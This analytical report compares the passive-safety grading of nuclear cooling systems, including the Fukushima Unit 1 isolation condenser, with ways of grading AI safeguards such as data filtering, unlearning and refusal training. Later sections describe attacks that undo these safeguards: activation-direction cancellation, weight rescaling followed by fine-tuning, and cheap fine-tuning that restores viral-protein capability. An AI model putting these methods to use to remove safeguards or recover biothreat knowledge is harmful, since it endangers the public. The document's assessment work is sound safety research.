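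Passive designs look better in comparisons of whole plants. Burgazzi cites a 2008 analysis by Dube, in which new designs with passive safety features had somewhat lower estimated frequencies of core damage than new designs with active systems. Both generally did better than plants already in operation. Such estimates can be too low if they count only component failures. Burgazzi notes that some accident sequences that appear harmless in a best-estimate calculation may lead to core damage in one that includes the uncertainty in natural circulation.

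In 2016, Burgazzi concluded that an active system becomes more reliable than a passive one when functional failure is taken into account, but a few paragraphs later he concluded that passive systems are neither better nor worse. His evidence fits the second conclusion better. He compares the designs in a table of 12 factors, six of which favour passive systems, including human error, ageing and external events. Several of the six that count against passive systems, such as the need for more complicated methods of analysis, make their reliability harder to estimate without necessarily making it lower. He also gives the factors no numerical weights, so the table cannot establish which design is more reliable overall.

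### What European regulators ask designers to show

WENRA's 2018 report concentrates on the technical characteristics of passive systems that matter for safety. The regulators considered the IAEA's definition of a passive system "quite flexible", since it covers everything from static barriers to complex systems with valves and electronic signals. All the systems that designers claimed to be passive met it, so WENRA saw no need to refine the definition or dispute anyone's use of the word. It excluded static barriers because existing codes already cover them well.

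This seems sensible, because WENRA has similar safety expectations for passive and active systems. Whatever label the system gets, the designer still has to show that it will start and, separately, that it will perform its function once started.

A system with few parts that change position may be more likely to start successfully, but WENRA still expects a case-by-case analysis. Performance can be harder to demonstrate. If the driving forces are low, the system may work only within a narrow range of conditions, and the designer has to identify everything that could push it outside that range, including small leaks and other effects that engineers can usually neglect. The designer also has to show that the system is not close to a "cliff edge", where a slight change in one condition would cause a large loss of performance.

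Conditions outside a passive system can also affect its performance. A heat exchanger cooled by the atmosphere may work less well on a hot day or in dusty air. A fire can disturb the temperature differences that drive the flow, and an earthquake can bend a pipe without breaking it. WENRA asks for an analysis of active systems whose operation could weaken the passive one, even if those active systems have no safety function.

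An assessor cannot settle these questions with computer models of the plant alone. Designers may have validated a model for pumped flow, and natural circulation can lie outside the range of those tests. WENRA says that new experiments may be necessary and warns that results from a small test rig can be hard to scale up to a full-size reactor. Experience from existing plants is of limited help because most of their systems are active. Even in new plants, active systems often handle minor disturbances first, so the passive ones may seldom operate.

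National regulators appear to take a similar view. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's nine-country survey, regulators said they consider functional failures in the same way for active and passive systems but put more emphasis on experiments for passive ones. Most had no specific requirements for analysing the reliability of passive systems, so a designer in those countries may know what to demonstrate but have no agreed method for demonstrating it.

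### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser with two loops, A and B. The condenser needed a signal to open its return valve, so it could be in category D at best. According to the American Nuclear Society, a condenser of this type holds enough water for about eight hours.

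The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), concluded that the condenser worked adequately until the tsunami arrived, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Loop B was shut off at 15:03, before the flooding, and did not run again. The water then cut off both alternating current and the direct current from the batteries.

Each loop had isolation valves inside the containment wall (1A and 4A in loop A) and outside it (2A and 3A). TEPCO explained in 2011 that the loss of direct current triggered an interlock, an automatic control that was supposed to close the inner valves. They did not close fully, and TEPCO could not tell how far open they remained. Members of an investigating committee of the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves had closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. The water in the tanks and gravity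 were still available, but the path between the reactor and the condenser was almost shut.

Closing the valves served a different safety function, confinement. Isolation valves seal pipes that pass through the containment so that a broken pipe cannot release radioactive steam. The interlock was therefore fail-safe for confinement but worked against cooling. The IAEA had anticipated this kind of conflict in 1991, when it wrote that "fail-safe" has meaning only for a stated failure in a stated situation.

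The accident also exposes a weakness in one of the tests for assigning a category. An assessor can treat a valve as a piece of pipe if the system would still work with the valve stuck in its normal position. Valves 1A and 4A were normally open, so they would pass, but they did not stay in their normal position when the power failed. The assessor has to check what a valve does when it loses each of its supplies, even if the system never needs it to move.

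The operators could not easily see what had happened. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee explains that the control room's readings of reactor pressure and water level came from electrical transmitters, which needed direct current converted from an alternating supply. The lamps that showed the positions of the condenser's valves also needed power. A mechanical pressure gauge worked without electricity, but it was in the reactor building.

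Some DC power came back temporarily, and the operators saw from the indicator lamps that valves 2A and 3A were closed. According to TEPCO, they opened both at 18:18 and saw steam, a sign that the condenser was removing heat. They had to judge the state of the cooling system largely by this steam, which soon stopped. They suspected, among other things, that the isolation signal had closed the inner valves, whose position they could not check, and they shut valve 3A at 18:25.

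Investigators disagree about how much cooling was lost as a result. In October 2011, TEPCO found loop A's tank 65% full, compared with a normal level of 80%. It concluded that the condenser had enough water and could have kept cooling the reactor if the operators had left valve 3A open. That is hard to reconcile with the Science Council members' view that the condenser had stopped working when the power failed. The tank level shows that the loop had removed some heat and had water left, but not how much steam could still get through the inner valves. TEPCO itself left open why the steam died away. Nearly closed valves could explain it, and so could a build-up of gas in the tubes, such as hydrogen from overheated fuel cladding.

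### Checks to record beside the category letter

The category can help an assessor decide where to look first. Functional failure is likely to be the main risk in a category B loop, which has no valve to jam. A category D system also needs evidence about its valve, signal and battery. For every category, the assessor should record the answers to the following questions next to the category letter.

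1. How much heat must the system remove, and for how long? The answer should include what happens when the period ends, such as who refills the pool and with what equipment.

2. What does every valve in the path do if it loses alternating current, direct current or both? This includes valves that are normally open. The order may matter, because a valve that receives a signal to close can stop halfway if its motor then loses power.

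3. How does capacity compare with load under the worst conditions the system has to withstand? The record should give the uncertainty in both, and say which figures come from experiments and which from judgement.

4. How likely is the system to fail to start, and how likely is it to start but remove too little heat? Separate figures show whether a better valve or a larger heat exchanger would do more good.

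5. Can the plant's staff test the system, and will they notice if it deteriorates? WENRA gives the example of a squib valve, which an explosive charge opens. A full test can destroy it. Maintenance also creates risks of its own, since a tool left in a pipe can obstruct a weak flow.

6. What happens if the system starts when nobody needs it? Some passive systems work by releasing pressure from the reactor, so an accidental start can cause a serious event.

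7. How will the operators know that the system is working, and what power do their instruments need? A cooling loop may run without electricity while the gauges that monitor it do not.

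## Questions that carry the nuclear criteria over to an AI model

The IAEA's criteria for a cooling system translate fairly well, by analogy, into questions about an AI model, except for the criteria about moving fluids and moving parts.

As with a reactor, the assessor first writes down the safety function and the equipment. Suppose a developer says that a model cannot help anyone make a virus more dangerous. The hazard is the model's ability to give that help, and the safety function is to keep users from getting it. The equipment may be the weights alone, if the developer publishes them, or a service with classifiers, a search tool and staff who review suspicious accounts.

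### Is the knowledge there at all?

For a reactor, the assessor first asks whether the design has eliminated the hazard. The equivalent question for an AI model is whether it has the dangerous knowledge. If it does not, nobody has to detect dangerous requests, because the model cannot answer them usefully.

The idea of excluding a hazard from a machine learning system is about ten years old. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, took the term "inherently safe design" from safety engineering and illustrated it with an airship. Filling the airship with something other than hydrogen removes the danger of fire, whereas equipment that keeps hydrogen from igniting only controls that danger.

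Varshney was concerned with a different hazard from dangerous knowledge. A complex model may learn quirks of its training data that do not hold in use, and then make harmful predictions, for example in medical diagnosis. He proposed using only models that people can interpret and leaving out input variables with no causal link to the outcome. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) added that explaining and repairing an opaque model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. By that standard, hardly any large language model is inherently safe, whatever its developer left out of the training data. The IAEA's advice to name the hazard is therefore just as useful for AI.

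An inherent safety characteristic also has to survive any change, inside the plant or outside it. For an AI model, such changes include fine-tuning and pasting a virology textbook into the prompt. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that either can circumvent data filtering and unlearning. On a strict reading, then, filtering does not eliminate the hazard. A more lenient reading is possible, because the IAEA's own example of a plant with no combustible materials presumably assumes that nobody brings any in. The assessor could accept that the hazard is absent from the model "as released", provided the record includes those words.

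A list of deleted documents does not settle the question either. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering works only if the developer finds almost every document that contributes to the capability. Even then, the model may reconstruct dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts left in the training data. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis.

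### Must anything recognise the request, act on it and keep acting?

If the hazard remains, the developer has to reduce the risk instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also distinguishes between eliminating a hazard and reducing its risk in AI safety cases. The assessor can then look for the signal, the force and the means to continue. The IAEA exempts walls and other structures from this test because they have only one state.

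Some AI safeguards also have only one state. A model that never learned virology processes a dangerous question the same way as a harmless one, but answers it badly. A model with refusal training has two states, because it answers most questions and declines some. It has to recognise the dangerous request, refuse it, and keep refusing when the user tries again. A classifier has to do much the same in separate software.

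Each step can fail. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, attackers have widely exploited the recognition step by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. A refusal may not last if the user returns to the subject ten messages later or spreads the request over several conversations. Rewording a request achieves much less when the model lacks the knowledge, because that protection doesn't depend on how the request looks.

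The criterion of needing a force carries over poorly to a language model. A reactor keeps producing heat after a power cut, which is why it benefits from passive cooling, but a language model without electricity produces nothing. A complete power cut is therefore safe. A partial one may not be, for example if the classifier's server goes down and the model keeps answering. In the IAEA's terms, the service is "fail-safe" against the loss of its classifier if it stops answering until the classifier is back.

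### Does any of this depend on a service outside the weights?

The IAEA's main test of passivity is whether a device needs external inputs. For an AI model, the natural boundary is the file of weights. Refusal training is inside it. Classifiers, limits on who may open an account, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation) are outside. Activation steering is also outside, since a program adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that steering can only suppress a capability.

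The weights are a sensible boundary for an open-weight model because the user can modify or bypass everything else. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the assessor could reasonably draw the boundary around the whole service, much as the IAEA counts a dedicated battery as an internal source. The assessor has to record which boundary they chose.

Knowledge can lie outside the weights too. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list several places where information may persist after a developer has removed it from the model, including long-term memory, caches and the document collections that a model searches before answering. They propose that a removal passes only if the remaining influence of the target, V, stays below a limit ε:

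V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p)

This has to hold for every path p by which the information could return, every attack condition a, and every time h when the tester checks. The system must also keep enough of its other abilities and change little elsewhere. If a known path hasn't been tested, the claim of removal is unsupported.

The requirement to check every path resembles the rule that a passive system takes the category of its least passive necessary part. Suppose a developer filters virology out of the training data, gives the model a web search tool and puts a classifier on the search results. The model can now find virology papers by searching, so only the classifier keeps them from the user, however thorough the filtering was.

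Category D excludes manual starts, and this rule carries over with little change. For an AI service, the assessor can ask whether a block takes effect automatically or waits for an employee to review a flagged conversation. If it waits, the user may have the answer before anyone reviews the conversation.

### Do moving fluids and moving parts have a counterpart?

Categories A, B and C differ only in what moves. In an AI model, the most obvious counterpart to a moving fluid is the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Activations flow whenever the model runs, whether it refuses, answers well or answers badly, so counting them as a fluid would leave category A empty, and category B would hardly distinguish one safeguard from another.

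In an AI model, the equivalent of a moving part might be a module that switches on when needed, such as a small built-in classifier. Refusal training needs no outside signal, because the dangerous request sets it off directly, as steam pressure opens a relief valve. This resemblance isn't enough to put it in category C, since category B systems also need no outside signal and only category C adds a moving part.

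The reason for separating categories B and C does not apply to an AI model either. The boundary is left over from the rejected "no moving parts" criterion, and software modules do not corrode or jam. An attacker may find a separate module easier to locate and delete than a behaviour spread across the network, but that concerns tampering rather than passivity.

Any match for B and C is therefore forced, and an assessor should leave them out. This departs less from the IAEA's scheme than it may seem to, since the IAEA thought the range from passive to active might well contain additional categories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It argues that it is an important lesson in itself to discover that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI. The lesson here is that the criteria about dependence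 carry over and those about physical motion do not.

### What AI researchers' own schemes put in order

AI researchers already sort safeguards in several ways. The closest to a grading scale comes from Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, who distinguish three levels of unlearning:

- Behavioural suppression: the model does not produce the unwanted material under ordinary prompting, but the knowledge may still be in the weights.
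- Representation-level attenuation: the knowledge is weaker in the model's internal representations, and an attacker may recover part of it.
- True forgetting: the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the material.

Shankar and colleagues pair each level with a type of attacker. Suppression protects only against an unsophisticated black-box attacker, who can send prompts and read the replies. Attenuation makes attacks harder for a gray-box attacker, who also knows something about the model's design or knows that the developer applied unlearning. Only true forgetting protects against a white-box attacker, who has the weights.

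The level a developer needs depends on the threat. Suppression may be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, and none of the methods in the survey achieves it. In one experiment that Shankar and colleagues cite, researchers cancelled certain directions in an unlearned model's activations without changing any of its weights. Its score on the biology questions of the WMDP test rose to 64.7%, about the same as its 64.4% before unlearning.

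The pairing with attackers is not entirely convincing. The survey calls gray-box conditions the most relevant to open-source models, although anyone who downloads such a model has white-box access. The top level is also overstated. A model that never saw the virology papers has nothing to recover, but an attacker with the weights can still teach it virology. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) treats recovering an old capability and acquiring a new one as different problems.

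Siddiqui and colleagues sort safeguards by the stage at which the developer intervenes. Data-based control changes what the model learns from, learning-based control changes its weights or representations, and system-based control puts guardrails around the finished model. They recommend combining all three, though the best type depends on the use. For open-weight models they prefer data-based control, because users can remove the other two. For an AI agent that can operate a bank account, they regard system-based control as a primary line of defence, because it can sometimes give a deterministic guarantee. If the surrounding software denies the agent access to the account, the agent cannot use it, whatever the model would otherwise have done.

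They treat the difference between suppression and removal as a separate matter. This is necessary because learning-based control includes both refusal training and unlearning, so an assessor cannot tell from the layer alone whether a developer has suppressed a capability or removed it.

The Frontier Model Forum lists five types of mitigation. Capability limitation includes filtering and unlearning, and behavioural alignment includes training a model to refuse. Detection and intervention covers classifiers and similar monitoring. Access control governs who may use the model and what it may connect to. The last type is support for outside defenders, such as sharing information with governments. Only capability limitation is meant to make the model itself unable to do something. The Forum does not rank the types, but it reported in 2025 that developers relied more on measures applied after deployment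 because they could implement and assess these more reliably.

Traditional safety engineering has the opposite preference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from a standard hierarchy of inherently safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. It therefore orders AI mitigations from data to model to system to the wider ecosystem, as a rough guide to their relative effectiveness. The evidence does not always match that order. In experiments on models of up to 1 billion weights, with medicine as a harmless stand-in, *DETER* (2026) found that suppressing a subject during pretraining made it substantially harder to teach the model later than filtering alone did.

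| Scheme | What it sorts | Ranking, strongest first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Reactor safety features | A, B, C, D | How little the feature needs from outside |
| Shankar and colleagues | Results of unlearning | True forgetting, attenuation, suppression | What an attacker can still recover |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | A developer's interventions | None | The stage at which the developer intervenes |
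| Frontier Model Forum | Mitigations | None | What the measure acts on |

### Why a self-contained safeguard can be cheap to undo

The table's two schemes for ranking safeguards can put the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a developer publishes a model fine-tuned to refuse virology questions. The refusals need no classifier, server or staff, so the safeguard is highly self-contained by the IAEA's criterion, but a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning may undo it.

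Another developer keeps a model on its own servers, with all its virology knowledge intact, and uses a classifier to block dangerous requests. This safeguard depends on the classifier, the security of the servers and the company's willingness to keep running both. But outsiders cannot fine-tune the model because they do not have its weights, and they may find the classifier harder to beat than the published model's refusals. If so, the hosted model is less self-contained than the published one but more resistant.

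The orders differ because being "inside" has a different value in each field. A reactor's external supplies can fail by accident, and a function that needs none of them is safe from those accidents. In an open-weight release, the attacker controls whatever is inside the weights. The IAEA had little reason to grade resistance to attack, and even its term "foolproof" covers only mistaken actions by people who mean well. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) draws on a catalogue of more than 100 risk strategies from engineering and other fields, and puts strategies against adaptive adversaries in a separate category.

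The difference is easy to miss in arguments for building safety into a model. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a parallel with early nuclear reactors, which relied on external devices to keep inherent weaknesses in check. Disasters such as Chernobyl taught engineers that this was not enough, and the paper argues that AI developers should likewise build human values into a model throughout training instead of adding safeguards at the end. That would make the safeguard more self-contained, but the model could still have the dangerous knowledge, and someone with the weights could try to train the values away.

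Treating fine-tuning as an outside condition, like an earthquake, would not let the IAEA's scale grade resistance to it, because the scale does not grade resistance to earthquakes either. A hardened wall is in category A whether it can withstand a weak earthquake or a strong one, and its designer has to demonstrate its strength separately.

Even a model's complete lack of knowledge does not determine how hard it is to restore a capability. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this with very small models. One of them multiplies its input x, which is either 1 or −1, by two weights, a and b. The correct answer is x itself. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer.

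An attacker then trains the model by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, here ½(ab − 1)². The size of the move is proportional to the slope of the error. If the model starts with a = 0 and b = 1, a single step of size 1 raises a to 1 and every answer is correct. If both weights start at 0, the slope is zero for each of them and the same training never changes anything. The two starting models give identical outputs, and neither contains any information about the answer, but only one resists this attack. (An attacker who looked at the weights could simply set b to 1.)

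Rosati and colleagues also tested the 6.9-billion-weight models of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered versions had resisted long fine-tuning. They multiplied one set of weights by 8 and divided a matching set by 8 in each of the filtered model's attention heads, which relate words to one another. This rescaling leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how it responds to training. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio, the rescaled model reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

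They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker takes this easy step. The runs were short, with only three repetitions, and the rescaled model still scored lower than the unfiltered one on questions outside the training set (54% versus 60%). The result weakens the earlier evidence for filtering without overturning it. A cost to restore is therefore incomplete unless the assessor names the attack.

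### Two separate sets of questions

A grade for a missing capability therefore needs two answers, and neither follows from the other. To establish what the inability depends on, the assessor can ask:

1. Which capability is missing, and from what: the weights alone or the whole service?
2. Does the model have the knowledge as released, or can it work it out from what it does know?
3. Does anything have to recognise a dangerous request, act on it and keep acting?
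4. Does any of that depend on software, a service or a person outside the weights, and what happens if that support is missing?
5. Can the knowledge come back through a prompt, a search tool or stored memory?

To establish what it costs to restore the capability, the assessor can ask:

1. What can the attacker change: only the prompts, the surrounding software, or the weights themselves?
2. Would the attacker be recovering something the model once learned or teaching it something new?
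3. How much data, computation or money would bring the capability to the level of an untreated model?
4. Which attacks has someone actually tried, and how hard did they look for a cheaper one?

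## Grading absent capabilities: models never trained on the material

To keep a capability absent, a developer has to exclude the relevant material from the training data before pretraining. Experiments on language models and on models of biological sequences show that this can leave a model with little measurable knowledge of a subject. They also show that someone who has the weights can often teach the model that subject with a tiny fraction of the computation used for pretraining.

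### How a data filter works

Pretraining data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to check, so developers filter it with software. The simplest filter is a blocklist of terms that seldom appear outside the unwanted subject. A classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled examples, instead scores each document from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to concern that subject. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold and pretrains the model on the rest.

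O'Brien and colleagues used both methods in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats, and after further checks they had a blocklist of 6,178 terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. In the two-stage version of the filter, a classifier scored the rest and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

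Any filter misses some documents on the subject and removes some unrelated ones. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are relevant. A lower threshold for removal raises recall but lowers precision.

On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision would be lower in a real corpus, where relevant documents are much rarer. The blocklist removed 8.4% of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, or 34.5 million. If one document in 1,000 was relevant, the blocklist would have missed about 8,000 relevant documents, and nearly 99% of what it removed would have been harmless.

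A developer who mainly wants to prevent leaks may accept removing more documents. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so it removed a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. In the last stage of training, this removed 5% of documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

The recall figure also has a weakness, because nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. The researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and news-style articles to widen the range, but recall may still be lower for forum posts or text in other languages.

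Developers seldom publish figures like these. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. "Harmful content" can also mean something other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexually explicit material and personal data as the categories it filters, and filters for individual harms are still to come. An assessor should therefore ask which subject the developer filtered, at what threshold, and with what recall.

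### Biological threat material in a language model

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several versions of their 6.9-billion-weight model, changing only the data. Their strong filter used only the blocklist throughout, while their weak filter added the classifier in the last stage, the final 50 billion tokens, which contain more scientific text.

The result was hard to measure because a model can do well on the WMDP-Bio questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they saw only the answer options, so the researchers removed those questions. On the remaining 868, where guessing has an expected score of 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%.

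In another version of the test, the tester never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The unfiltered model scored 36%, the strongly filtered one 24% and the weakly filtered one 27%.

Filtering removed practically all the measurable knowledge according to the second format, but only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing according to the first. To test whether less exposure to multiple-choice questions explained the remaining difference, the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two percentage points and the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model did have less knowledge of the subject.

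Removing too much data did little visible damage to general performance. Across four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. But none of these models was very capable. The researchers stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so the experiment cannot show how a filter would perform on a far more capable model.

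The fine-tuning attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, training the models twice on 24,453 papers, including those from which experts had written the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point. A later study of protein models describes the same experiment as showing that recovery takes up to that much training. An assessor who finds "resists up to 10,000 steps" in a safety case should ask for the scores at the last step. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

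### Single tokens and larger models

If an article about greenhouse vegetables contains one sentence on salmonella, a developer who filters whole documents has to either keep the sentence or lose the article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. They tried letting the model process the medical tokens as context without learning to predict them, and separately tried replacing those tokens with a placeholder.

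The researchers trained models with 521 million weights, using a range of filtering thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering out individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering out whole documents did.

They also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to test the effect of size. They measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with placeholders did no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. With both methods, the gap in computation grew with model size.

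Text-prediction tests may exaggerate the effect, because token filtering acts directly on what the model learns to predict, but the exam results also support it. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. Their free-form answers were also poor, including one that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

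Filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, but much more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the results do not show that a large filtered model knows less medicine than a small one. The widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models is evidence that the filter works, but an inability argument needs evidence about the filtered model's absolute capability, which may still rise with size.

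The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. They found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although a lower threshold can compensate if the developer accepts worse performance elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering. Experiments on models with 1.8 billion or 6.9 billion weights cannot settle this for the largest models.

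### Viral proteins in protein models

A protein language model is trained on strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The developer hides some of the amino acids, and the model learns to predict them. Researchers can then use the model to estimate, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. These models are much smaller than leading language models, and their developers typically publish the weights.

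Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained ESM-2 family models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. They could filter more exactly than is possible with text because the database records which organism each protein comes from. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of all entries), and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

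Filtering mostly hurt performance on viral tasks, and it hurt larger models more. In one task, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers compared each ranking with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins and hardly changed it across 186 on other proteins. At 650 million weights, the drop on viral proteins was 0.068, and in smaller models it was not statistically significant. In another task, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model did 2.8 percentage points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on others.

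These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Most of the loss in the ability to rank mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The correlation fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An assessor who saw only the average would therefore overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model on influenza.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each).

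| Weights in the model | To restore prediction of viral sequences | To restore ranking of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Restoring the capability cost more in larger models but remained cheap. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs. Full recovery needed at most about 0.4% of that, or under $80 of computing time, far less than the 10% buffer in the sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues. At 650 million weights, prediction of sequences from pathogens of concern recovered after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, sooner than the 4.1 to 4.6 in the table, which is for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses.

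The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once, ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses even without a filter, and none of the tasks measures the ability to cause harm. But the attack was also simple, and one that takes fewer resources may exist.

### Narrow models as the strongest case for absence

A capability is most likely to be truly absent from a model that handles only one kind of data. Labels on the data let developers filter it almost exactly. A user cannot supply the missing knowledge by pasting a virology textbook into the prompt, because the model does not process English. The model also seems to learn less from neighbouring subjects. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the model with 650 million weights predicted sequences from the remaining families about as well as before, so it appears to learn each family mainly from that family's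 own proteins.

Evo 2, a prominent example, is a DNA language model trained on genomes from all domains of life, according to *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, the organisation behind the model. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people) but kept those that infect bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that researchers have since used Evo 2 to help design viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli*.

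In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well the exclusion held in the version with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on one group of closely related viruses at a time, always holding back one species. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single chip, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data.

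More distant relatives were harder to predict. With a whole genus (the next level up from species) held back, 1,000 training steps improved prediction by about 20% for papillomaviruses, still short of the level for harmless sequences. For herpesviruses, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker therefore needs sequences fairly close to the target, which gives some support to restricting access to the most dangerous sequences.

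The exclusion had left Evo 2 almost unable to rank mutations in human viruses, with a correlation of 0.034. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised this to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model trained without a filter. Wei and colleagues got 0.159 without fine-tuning by using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations with 5,600 measured mutations. A similar probe, fitted to only 37 influenza samples, predicted other strains' deadliness in mice with a correlation of 0.46.

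Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had probably learned something about these viruses despite the filter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For comparison, they probed Llama 3.1, a general language model that its developer had not trained on DNA sequences. It reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score on mutations and more than half on virulence, so much of the signal does not depend on anything Evo 2 learned from genomes. The correlations are also modest, and Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2 is not readily exploitable.

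Other work also indicates that the exclusion is reversible. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, partly restored the capability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so nobody can say how much of the lost capability fine-tuning restored. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users also fine-tuned the first Evo model on viral data that its developers had removed. It adds that the Evo models are among the few biological design tools with any such safeguard.

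### How absence fails, and how each failure shows

If relevant documents leak through the filter, the released model has some of the knowledge and scores above chance when given only the question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in their *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards that it is difficult to ensure that all harmful material is gone from datasets of this size. To find out whether leaks explain an above-chance score, a developer can train small models with progressively stricter filters and see whether the score falls. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter gave no lower multiple-choice score than the weak one. That hints at another cause, such as tricks for guessing the answer, although the two filters differed only in the last stage of training.

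Inference from harmless material is harder to detect because there is no harmful document to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. In the protein study, for example, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but only 33% on a separate set of 16 viral experiments. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

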